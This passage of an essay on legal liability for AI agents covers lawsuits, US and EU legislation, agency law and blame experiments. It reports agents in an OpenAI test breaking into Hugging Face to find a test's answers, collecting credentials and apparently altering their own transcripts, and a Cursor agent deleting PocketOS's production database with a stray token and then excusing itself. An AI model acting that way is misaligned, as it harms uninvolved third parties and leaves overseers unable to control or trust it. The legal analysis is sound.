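The computer crime law gives the right to claim damages to the computers' owner. LASST doesn't own the computers that the agents entered, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law instead. That law lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction and the return of money they have lost, but not damages, which probably explains why the suit asks for none. LASST must still show a loss of its own, and it says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association that had spent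 staff time resisting a health insurer's policy, provided the time was separate from the lawsuit. LASST has a reasonable chance of meeting this requirement, though OpenAI could argue that holding briefings is an advocacy group's normal work.

The Unfair Competition Law also gives LASST a way to avoid the question of knowledge. It covers unfair business practices as well as unlawful ones, and a plaintiff generally need not prove that the company intended harm. Lotz reports that the suit challenges OpenAI's decisions to disable cyber safeguards and to set agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. People made those decisions on purpose. A court could find the decisions unfair without deciding what anyone knew about Hugging Face.

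The proposed injunction fits the problem less well. Part of it would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through agents. If nobody at OpenAI knew in July, the break-in could have happened without violating that order. An order to run monitors on every such test, or to follow OpenAI's own new rule on severe alerts, would be easier to enforce because a judge could check whether the company had complied.

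### The bills in Congress

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to change the CFAA itself. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would expose operators and developers of AI agents to criminal and civil liability. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. The US and state attorneys general could bring cases.

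The developer's test is the more demanding one for the industry. Any company that builds a leading coding model should know that the model can hack, especially since these companies measure this ability. The second condition would nearly always be met, so cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI had reduced its agents' own safeguards for the July test, so it would have had to argue that the isolation around the agents was reasonable. Prosecutors could not apply the bill to that case, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after they acted.

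Before the two senators announced their bill, Roll Call described Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design" by AI firms and "reckless deployment" by users. That standard differs from "should have known", because a developer that honestly never considered a risk may well be negligent without being reckless. Murphy says executives could go to prison under the bill, and many criminal lawyers dislike imprisoning people for a risk they didn't notice. A civil penalty for the same failure is much less controversial.

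The operator's test could excuse careless users. If a small business gives an agent a vague goal and broad access with no idea what the agent might do, it doesn't know that the agent will hack anybody. The business may also be less able than the developer to judge the risk, so the lighter test is defensible. But a large bank with its own security team would get the same leniency, even though it is better able to judge the risk than a small business.

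The bill was still at an early stage in October. According to Hawley's news release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators announced the bill, while Graham (2026) wrote the same day in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it.

A second proposal, the CLAIM Act, was less advanced. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 7 October as draft legislation that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties need this help more than customers, who can at least read their contract with the developer before signing it. Hugging Face had agreed to nothing and had no way to know that someone else's test was running.

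Liu reports that Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That would remove the need to prove intent in the worst cases. It probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents took credentials and data but hurt nobody, unless Congress defined critical infrastructure broadly.

### When it helps the victim that AI is a thing

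At the hearing, Hawley called AI agents "a product" and said their makers should be responsible when a recklessly made one does serious damage. This also frames AI as a tool, but Andrew Ferguson would hold the person using the hammer responsible, whereas product liability applies to the company that made it when the head flies off.

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect: the product left the factory different from its design, its design is unreasonably dangerous, or it lacks a necessary warning. For the first kind, the maker is liable however careful it was. Under this rule, courts don't have to ask what the maker knew or what the product intended, so an AI agent that "decides" to delete a patient's records is treated the same way as a toaster that catches fire.

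The advantage is greatest for a victim who can persuade a court that the software is a product. In a Florida case over the death of a teenager who had been using a chatbot, Character Technologies argued that it offered a service. It had good reason to do so, since a service provider is normally liable only for carelessness. In May 2025 a federal judge let the product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

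Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle this point nationally. Senator Hawley's office wrote in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that the bill would classify AI systems as products. Federal and state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous product, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The bill's text on congress.wiki has separate sections for developers and deployers, and both concern harm to a business or a consumer.

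Product liability is less strict for AI than its reputation suggests. A company is liable for a faulty copy of its product however careful it was, but copies of a model are normally identical, so such defects will be rare. Most claims will allege a bad design, and many American courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. That is close to asking whether the developer was careless, though the victim doesn't have to prove what anyone at the company was thinking. Courts also tend to refuse product claims for purely financial losses. American product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI was testing its agents in-house, so even a generous court might find that the break-in involved no product that had been sold or distributed.

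The European Union has gone furthest in writing this approach into law. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

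Under the directive, an injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the product's ability to go on learning affects its safety. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Without these rules, a person harmed by an agent would have to explain to the court how its neural network works.

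A manufacturer whose product behaves unpredictably has only a narrow defence. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and member states can remove even that defence for some products. The company's own ignorance doesn't count, because the test is what was known anywhere. After the summer of 2026, a developer would struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered that an agent stuck on a task may look for a way out of its test environment.

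Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. If a household's agent deletes the family photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them. PocketOS could not have claimed for its customer database, and Hugging Face could not have claimed at all. A model that went on sale on 1 December 2026 falls under the 1985 rules, unless the company later modifies it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

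For losses that fit none of these categories, a legislature could drop the requirement to prove fault or a defect. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with a no-fault scheme, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame, and with a scheme that gives companies immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. A no-fault scheme would help a business if a carefully run agent deleted its records, but it would leave unanswered whether the agent's owner had done anything wrong.

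### Judging conduct without a mind

Product liability leaves out intent, but that approach doesn't work for every law. Defamation, copyright and fraud all have rules that depend on what a speaker or copier knew or intended, and a company could avoid those rules by having software do the speaking and copying.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should stop looking for intentions in current AI programs, because they have none in the human sense. They propose that courts either apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, or treat an AI as though it intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. Responsibility would then fall on the people and companies that design and use the program. Ayres and Balkin's guiding principle is that nobody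 should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

Ayres and Balkin's principle gives Ohm's substitution a legal use. If a security firm's employee had broken into Hugging Face to look for a test's answers, the firm could not have defended the conduct as reasonable. Under the principle, the firm should have no better defense when an AI agent does the same thing. Ayres and Balkin also combine two positions that the public debate tends to treat as opposed, since they call AI systems agents but deny that the systems have intentions, and still hold people responsible.

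The difficulty is deciding whose conduct to compare with the standard. A court could ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care over its test, in which case a careful company isn't liable even when its agents behave appallingly. Or it could ask whether the agents behaved as a reasonable human tester would, which makes the company liable for every lapse, however careful it was. The second approach is much stricter and comes close to making a company liable for its agents as an employer is for its staff. It is also easier to apply, because a human tester clearly mustn't break into a stranger's servers, while experts can disagree about how to isolate a test.

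Objective standards fit compensation better than punishment. A court that treats a foreseeable result as intended can fairly make a company pay for it. Sending an executive to prison on the same basis would punish someone for an intention the law attributed to a machine.

Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Hanwen Chang, in *Operational Agency*, make more use of evidence about the system itself. They propose a legal fiction, which a court treats as true for a limited purpose while knowing it isn't. The court would examine three observable features of an AI system. How far it pursues goals would stand in for intent, how well it predicts consequences would stand in for foresight, and the quality of its safety design would stand in for care. The system would not become a legal person, but the findings would help the court trace fault to the people who built and ran it.

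In the Hugging Face case, the agents pursued a goal across several companies' systems, and some of them wrote that what they were doing was wrong. Under the fiction, this is evidence of both purpose and foresight. The safety design was poor, at least because agents that recognised the wrong had no effective instruction or means to report it to a human. A court could then ask who had failed to provide these.

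Tracing fault from the agent to a person is still the hard part. An agent may foresee a consequence that none of its makers foresaw, and its foresight is then weak evidence of their fault. The method also depends on records that the agents may have altered, as METR found in some of the July transcripts. And a developer might learn to train agents to write less incriminating reasoning. Those agents would look more innocent in court, and their overseers would have less to read.

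## What the law of agency offers for delegated machines

If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over on the job, the driver's employer has to pay, even if the employer chose the driver well and had no part in the accident. The victim has to show that the driver was careless but not what the employer knew. This is vicarious liability, which means being liable for someone else's wrong because of your relationship to them. It belongs to the law of agency, which courts developed over centuries for people who act through other people. If the same rule covered AI agents, a victim would have much less need to find a human with a guilty state of mind.

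### How the law governs a human delegate

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The definition in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires both sides' agreement and the principal's control, so paying someone isn't enough to make them your agent. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, describes a company that gave $8,000 to the operator of a website and was later sued over a message posted there. The operator was not the company's agent because the company had no right to control what the operator published.

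An agent has actual authority to do whatever it reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a manager who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The manager picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends the document by FedEx for $150, although other services cost $100 and $75. The manager never mentioned FedEx, but the assistant probably had implied authority to use it, though not to charter a helicopter.

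Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent has authority, if that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. DeMott illustrates its limits with the case of a man who bought scrap railway cars from CSX, an American railway company, using an email address at recoveryexpress.com. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and CSX sued Recovery Express, which had let him use its office and email. CSX lost because a company email address is very little evidence of what its holder may buy. The judge wrote that otherwise even the night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president.

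The outsiders won an older case that DeMott also describes. Thomas Edison's record company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. The company had secretly told its agent to promise them payment only out of each recital's revenue, but the agent offered the usual unconditional fee. The court held the company to the agent's offer because no singer would have guessed that the agent's authority had such an unusual limit.

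A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the assistant leases a photocopier without permission, and the manager learns the terms and keeps using the machine, the lease is as binding as if the manager had approved it from the start. The principal normally has to know the important facts and can't accept only the favourable parts of a deal.

Agents owe their principals loyalty, so an assistant that hires a courier may not take a secret commission from it. They must also obey lawful instructions, take reasonable care and pass on information the principal would want. In return, the principal reimburses them for authorised expenses. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that agents generally can't hand their work to sub-agents unless they reasonably believe the principal consents, or an emergency leaves no time to ask. An agent that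 appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

Employers are vicariously liable mainly for their employees, and only for wrongs committed within the scope of their work. A driver who stops for coffee is probably still at work, but one who takes the van away for the weekend is on what courts call a "frolic", and the employer usually doesn't have to pay for accidents on the trip. A company generally isn't vicariously liable for independent contractors, whose methods it doesn't control, although it may be liable for choosing a bad one.

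The careless driver is personally liable too, and following orders is no defence. The victim can therefore sue the driver as well as the employer, and the driver has a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the employer.

### A typewriter or an employee

According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that a program is not a person that can hold legal rights and owe duties. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, agency law treats the user as it would if any other instrument had failed. DeMott adds that a malfunctioning program is not like an employee on a frolic, who has left the employer's work to pursue personal ends.

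This is the legal form of calling AI a tool, and it has mixed results for victims. If a delivery driver crashes through carelessness, his employer has to pay however well it trained him, unless he had left his work to pursue his own ends. If the van's brakes fail instead, the firm can't use that defence, but it may owe the victim nothing if it maintained them properly. Treating an AI agent as an instrument therefore removes one defence, but the victim usually has to prove that the user was careless or that the product was defective. If the agent is treated as an employee, the victim doesn't have to prove that the user was careless, but the user can argue that the agent was acting outside its job.

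That argument could matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. The agents that tried to find out how OpenAI's test was marked were arguably still doing the work OpenAI had given them, though by unacceptable means. The agents that dropped their own tasks to collect access for the group look more like employees on a frolic. This defence becomes stronger the more independently an agent behaves, so comparing agents to employees could bring back a version of the autonomy defence. California's ban on the autonomy defence might prevent that, but no court has decided whether the ban extends this far.

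Kolt considers the typewriter comparison outdated because modern agents exercise discretion and can deceive their users. This description is fair, but it doesn't answer DeMott, whose argument was that programs lack legal personhood. A more capable program still can't own anything or owe anyone a duty.

### Contracts made by software

Contract law solved part of this problem decades ago without making software a legal agent. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, and a federal statute of 2000 contains similar rules. Both use "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it. The name is misleading, because the official commentary to the uniform act calls such a program a machine and a tool of the person who uses it. Two programs can form a contract even if no human on either side knows about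 it at the time.

If a company's AI purchasing assistant orders printer toner, the company has bought the toner. The seller doesn't have to ask whether the assistant consented to anything or believed it had authority. Calling the assistant a tool works very well for ordinary purchases because it leaves no doubt about who the buyer is.

The rule is less helpful when a program makes a bad deal. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led trading programs to exchange two currencies at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and the trader who had profited sued. Quoine argued that the trader must have known the price was a mistake. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known, because the program had only followed its code, and ruled for the trader. An agent built on a language model may have no programmer who considered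 the price.

The uniform act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. This might help someone who types 100 instead of 10 when ordering boxes, but a company whose own agent makes that mistake would have to rely on another rule.

None of this covers harm outside a contract. Attributing an agent's order for toner to a company settles who must pay for it, but when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, there is no contract to attribute to anyone.

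### Extending the rules to machines

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong. In his example, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify what to sell, whom to sell it to or which marketing methods are acceptable. A human agent would have to infer what the principal reasonably wanted, and sometimes ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask too, though users would save no work if an agent asked about everything.

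Agency law also relies on motives that machines may not have. An employer can offer a manager a share of the profits, but a bonus won't motivate software that doesn't value money. Developers could perhaps train an agent to care about its own wealth, but its interests would then compete with its user's, which is the problem bonuses exist to solve. Bonuses also don't help when an agent fails because it can't do the task, which happens often.

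Supervision and dismissal also have problems. People can't watch every action of an agent that works faster than they do, and a second AI watching it may share its faults. Switching an agent off may be expensive once a business depends on it. Kolt therefore regards agency law as a starting point, and argues for new technical and legal arrangements that would make agents' activities visible and their makers liable.

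Kolt also doubts that an agent should be loyal only to its user. An AI agent that runs an online shop solely in the owner's interest might charge vulnerable customers more. A human manager could do the same, and consumer law applies to both, but the example shows why a duty to serve the principal can't by itself protect anyone else.

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), the legal scholar Anat Lior makes more direct use of vicarious liability, drawing an analogy with respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. The AI would take the employee's place, and the people or companies behind it would be strictly liable, as an employer is. The AI wouldn't need money of its own, because its role in the analogy is to link the harm to a person or company that can pay.

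The obvious difficulty is deciding who the employer is. When one firm lends another a crane and its operator, courts have long asked which firm controlled the work at the moment of the accident. With a coding agent, the user, the deployer and the developer each control something, so this test will often identify all three. A legislature could name one of them in advance, but that would be a policy choice that the analogy with employment doesn't settle.

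A court would also have to decide whether the AI had done wrong, since an employer is liable only for an employee's wrongful acts. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards could help, because they don't depend on the software's intent.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that in high-stakes settings, such as government, developers should build agents that refuse to break important laws even when their principals order them to. A human agent has to follow only lawful instructions and can go to prison for carrying out a criminal order. Anyone planning a large crime therefore needs helpers who might refuse, confess or go to the police. AI agents that were loyal to their principals but indifferent to the law, which O'Keefe and his co-authors call "AI henchmen", would remove this obstacle.

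Vicarious liability does little to stop people from using AI agents as henchmen. It gives a principal a reason to prevent wrongs it doesn't want to pay for, but a corrupt official who orders an illegal act wants it to happen and may not expect a court to intervene. The four scholars would place legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them the full rights of a person. In practice, developers would train agents to comply with those duties and test whether they do.

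Two problems remain. Many laws are vague, so an agent that refused whenever it was in doubt would be nearly useless, while one that always gave its principal the benefit of the doubt would offer little protection. An agent can also understand a rule and still break it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident described their own conduct as unethical and carried on. But an agent that would help with anything seems much worse, particularly in the hands of a government.

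### Rules for people, limits for software

Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland rejects the starting point of these proposals. According to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), he argues from British, Australian and American law that "AI agent" is a technological label and doesn't describe a legal relationship. AI systems can't agree to anything, hold property or take on a duty of loyalty. This is right as a statement of current law, and it is compatible with Lior's analogy. A legislature could still decide to hold users liable for their software as employers are for their staff.

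McCullagh also considers agents that criminals have hacked or tricked. Developers and deployers are ordinarily liable only if they contributed to the risk, for example through poor security, and even then the hacker's crime may break the chain of causation between their carelessness and the harm. Treating the agent as an employee wouldn't help the victim much, because a hijacked agent is working for the hijacker. McCullagh thinks this gap in victims' protection may justify strict liability or compulsory insurance.

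Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, agree that software can't be a legal agent. They use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. Human agents stay within their authority partly because they fear lawsuits and dismissal, but engineers can make a program unable to exceed its authority. They would do this mainly through the application programming interface, or API, which one program uses to send requests to another. The receiving program can check the sender's identity and refuse the request.

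In one hypothetical case, Marla, an absent-minded historian, asks an agent to find books on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other, and the cheapest copy of one book now costs $24 million, as happened with a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. The agent tries to buy it, but Marla's card company declines the payment because the price is above her credit limit. This safeguard works without anyone having to teach the agent what a historian can afford.

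Desai and Riedl's second safeguard is training. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but they point out that an agent could be all three and still be disloyal. Suppose a user asks for a record player costing less than $450. Because one shop pays the AI company a commission, the agent buys the player there for $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The user gets what she asked for and may never learn about the cheaper one. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

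The problem is built into how some models rank their instructions. In its published specification from February 2025, OpenAI told its models to put the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the product, and then the user's. Desai and Riedl conclude that if such a model were legally an agent, it would be the agent of the company that deployed it. They want developers to train models to be loyal and to disclose that they are AIs acting for someone. This proposal is probably the most useful thing they take from agency law, and it adopts the law's duties without its penalties.

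They also fear courts relying on agency law itself. The more courts describe software as a representative with powers of its own, the easier it becomes to argue that software should be a legal person, and companies could then use that status as the liability shield Bryson warned of. That risk is real but avoidable, because vicarious liability makes the company pay.

Desai and Riedl's confidence in existing software is less convincing. Shopping is a favourable example because banks and card companies lose money on bad payments and have spent decades building checks. A file storage company loses much less when a customer's files disappear. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that some agents can get around an interface's limits by typing any command a person could, but they reply that such agents would still need valid credentials. That requirement gives some protection against a stranger, but less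 against an agent that finds credentials its owner has left accessible.

### Without consent, property or fear of dismissal

The doctrines of agency law depend on different people, which largely decides how well each of them works when the delegate is a machine.

| Doctrine | What it depends on | Does it work for an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The delegate's agreement | No, but a statute can do without it |
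| Actual authority | What the delegate reasonably believed | Yes, if courts ask what a reasonable person would have believed |
| Apparent authority | What the principal did and the outsider believed | Yes |
| Ratification | The principal's informed choice | Yes |
| Loyalty and obedience | The delegate's conscience, or fear of losing money or work | Only as goals for the developer |
| Responsibility for sub-agents | Someone who can answer for them | Only if it passes to the person or company behind the first agent |
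| Vicarious liability | The delegate's wrong and the principal's money | Yes, if courts can judge the machine's conduct |
| The delegate's own liability | The delegate's property | No |

The rules between a principal and third parties still work fairly well when the agent is a machine. Suppose a shop privately tells its sales agent never to offer more than 10% off, but the agent offers a customer 15%. If such discounts are normal in the trade, the customer, like Edison's singers, should get that price. A customer who talked the agent into selling a new car for a dollar would have no such claim, because they could not reasonably believe the agent had authority to make that sale.

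Air Canada's defence in the Moffatt case looks even weaker under agency law. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". But agency law would normally have made the airline liable for wrong advice from a human at the ticket desk, so calling the chatbot an agent in the legal sense would have hurt the airline's case.

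Ratification works in principle but depends on people paying attention. A manager who reads about an unauthorised purchase and keeps the goods has approved it, but a manager whose agent makes a thousand purchases a day may not know about any particular one. If a principal knowingly accepts a deal without learning the details, courts can sometimes treat the principal as having taken the risk, and they may need to do so often with AI agents. Otherwise a company could leave its logs unread, keep the purchases that turned out well and disown the rest.

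Sub-agents are a harder case for agency law. Kolt notes that AI agents can create further agents or hire humans to do what they can't do themselves. A human agent who does this stays responsible to the principal, but an AI agent can't be responsible to anybody. The natural solution is to treat everything these sub-agents and hired humans do as the act of whoever started the first agent. That is simple for outsiders, but it puts a heavy burden on a user who didn't know the agent would recruit help.

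The greatest loss in delegating to a machine is the delegate's own caution. A human contractor who is about to delete a company's files may hesitate for fear of being sued or never working again. Switching off an AI agent stops that copy from doing more damage, but the prospect of being switched off probably doesn't make the agent hesitate, and the same model keeps working for thousands of other customers. Some scholars would restore this caution by making the machine itself liable, which would require giving it something to lose.

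### Who answers for PocketOS?

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, adds the customer's side of the PocketOS deletion. On 24 April 2026, the company's Cursor agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit the credential problem in the test environment and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. PocketOS had created the stray access token only for adding and removing web addresses, but Railway's system accepted it for everything, including deletion. Crane says nothing had warned PocketOS of this.

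When Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, without verifying this or checking Railway's documentation. It quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them, and wrote, "you never asked me to delete anything". The agent's account is weak evidence of why it acted, but the command it ran and the rule it had received are on record.

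Under agency law, the literal wording of an instruction doesn't settle what a delegate may do, because actual authority depends on what the delegate could reasonably believe the principal wanted. Deleting a storage volume isn't a command in git, a program for tracking versions of code, but someone whose employer forbids irreversible changes to code still can't reasonably infer permission to destroy the customer database. The agent might have had implied authority to delete a disposable test copy, but only if it had taken care to establish that the volume was one.

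The agent had no actual authority to delete the volume, even though it had the token. Kolt quotes Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, who observed that someone can use a delegated power for more purposes than they are permitted to. An office cleaner who finds the key to the safe can open it but has no permission to. PocketOS may have been careless to leave the token within reach, but that didn't authorise the agent to use it.

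Railway could argue for apparent authority, since it received a valid token from its customer's account. A token is better evidence than the email address in the railway car case, because its purpose is to show that the customer approves a request. But apparent authority must come from something the principal did. PocketOS had asked for a token to manage web addresses, and Railway had given every token unlimited power. Railway would probably do better to rely on its contract, as cloud providers commonly make customers responsible for whatever happens under their credentials. PocketOS didn't ratify the deletion, since Crane complained publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

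The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. The newer backups were gone too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old one and began to rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The missing data was eventually recovered, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, so the lasting harm was mainly lost business and many hours of work.

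| Who suffered the loss? | Who pays if the agent is a tool? | Who pays if agency law applies by analogy? |
|---|---|---|
| The car rental firms | PocketOS, if it broke its contracts or was careless | PocketOS, even if it was careful, unless its contracts limit this |
| PocketOS itself | PocketOS, unless it has a good claim against Cursor, Anthropic or Railway | The agent in theory, but it has no money, so again PocketOS |

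For the rental firms, the two approaches differ less than the debate suggests. PocketOS had promised them a working service, so they would probably turn to it first under either approach. Under vicarious liability, they would not have to prove that PocketOS was careless, but that would matter more to someone who had no contract with the company.

The difference is greater for PocketOS's own loss. If a human contractor had ignored the rules and deleted the database, PocketOS could have sued the contractor for disobedience and lack of care, along with any consulting firm that employed the contractor. Under agency law, PocketOS has the same complaint against its AI agent but nobody to collect from. Tool framing at least directs attention to the companies that made and connected the tool. Cursor had advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop an agent from destroying live systems, and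 Railway's interface required no confirmation. Even so, Desai and Riedl expect software companies' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss outside a contract. Crane contacted lawyers, but PocketOS may well have to bear most of its own costs.

Agency law could offer PocketOS more if Cursor, the company, were the agent and its software were only its tool. Cursor would then owe PocketOS obedience and care, and it has money to pay damages. But an agent must consent to the role, and Cursor sold a subscription to a program without ever agreeing to do PocketOS's work under PocketOS's control. A company that charges for each completed job, as a human contractor would, might find it harder to argue that it had only supplied a tool.

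Crane's own proposals are closer to Desai and Riedl's. He wants cloud providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, limit each token to particular operations, and store backups separately from the data they copy. He writes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". All three measures were technically possible in April 2026, and he says Railway's customers had been asking for limited tokens for years. Software can restrain an agent more reliably than a threat of dismissal, but a company must first decide that the restraint is worth building.

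## Whether the label changes blame and attention

A company's decision to build the restraints Crane wants depends partly on who its managers expect will be blamed when an agent fails. Andrew Ferguson objects to human-sounding language about AI because he thinks it helps companies escape that blame. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has similarly argued that saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility look more ambiguous than saying a company configured, tested and deployed the system. Critics of the word "tool" fear that it directs blame at whoever was using the system. Both sides are predicting how people react to words, which experiments can test.

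### Giving a machine a name and a hobby

Human-sounding descriptions seem to shift some blame onto the machine. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three online studies that described AI systems that had done something wrong and asked participants who was responsible. In the first study, with 180 people, seeing more of a mind in the AI correlated with blaming it more. The other two studies varied how the AI was described.

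In one of these, 163 people read about an AI that put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines, or one that censored important news. Some participants also learned the AI's name, height, hobbies and favourite film. These details raised the rating of the AI's fault from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. The company's rating also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

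In the last study, 101 people read about a video service that showed violent cartoons to a three-year-old, then divided responsibility among five parties. When the AI was described as "Tony", who could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar, its share rose from about 6% to 10%, and the company's fell from 29% to 23%. This only weakly supports Ferguson's worry, because the shares had to total 100%, so any increase in Tony's share had to reduce someone else's. Joo also used one-tailed tests, and neither difference would have been significant at the 5% level in the usual two-tailed test.

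Companies are more likely to describe their software as acting than as having personal tastes, and describing it as acting seems to matter less. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) gave 122 American students a story about "Dr. A.I.", whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital. In one version the AI "made an error", and in the other the company's system generated a bad recommendation. On a 100-point scale, the AI's average responsibility was 50 in the first version and 49 in the second, and the company's was 72 and 69. The wording had an effect only in statistical models that accounted for each student's experience with AI. In those models, less experienced students blamed the AI more when the story presented it as an actor, and the company's responsibility fell, although its raw average was slightly higher in that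 version.

A much larger experiment found little or no effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read several pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. The articles came in two versions, one of which described the technology in more human terms. For example, a sentence about what nobody fully understands referred to how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version and to "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. When results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of wording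 on any of the three rankings.

Hou and colleagues had a separate group read articles about AI catastrophe, to check that one sitting could change people's views. The articles changed readers' views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing, but not how they ranked users and developers. Ranking three parties may therefore be too coarse to detect a modest shift in blame.

The experiments also differ in that Joo's participants judged the same machine that had been given a personality, whereas Hou and colleagues' participants read about AI in general and then judged other systems. The results suggest that a persona can shift some blame onto a machine, but that a single article's choice of verbs probably has little effect. The evidence that the company benefits in either case is weak.

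### When the machine chooses the crime

An AI system's actions affect blame far more than these differences in wording do. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which British and American participants answered questions about an AI that hacked bank accounts. In the second study, with about 160 people, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47 when the user told the AI to hack the accounts. When the user only asked it to make money and the AI chose to hack the accounts, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. In a third version, the AI also set its own goal, and the ratings hardly changed further.

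People were right to blame the user less for an innocent request. The change in the AI's blame rating is more revealing, because the AI carried out the same hack each time. Participants rated each party separately, so they could have blamed the AI more without blaming anyone else less.

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had either ignored worrying security tests or never run them. Participants judged the developer a major cause in both cases, and how much they blamed it did not differ significantly between the version in which the AI followed orders and the one in which it chose the crime. This is evidence against the fear that an autonomous machine will draw blame away from the company that built it. But the result may depend on the vignettes stating exactly what the developer had done wrong, which the public seldom knows after a real incident.

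When the AI chose the crime, adding the developer lowered the user's blame ratings but barely changed the AI's. Dividing the AI into a language model and a separate component that carried out its plans also reduced the user's blame, from 50 to 28. Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups in these comparisons at different times, so differences between participants may explain part of these results. Still, real agents often combine parts from several companies, and people may blame the user less once they learn this.

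People who accept the word "tool" may still blame the machine. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study of driving assistants. Participants insisted that the AI-powered assistants were just tools, but still held them partly responsible for how the drivers fared. They didn't do this with an instrument that had no AI.

### When nobody may blame the machine

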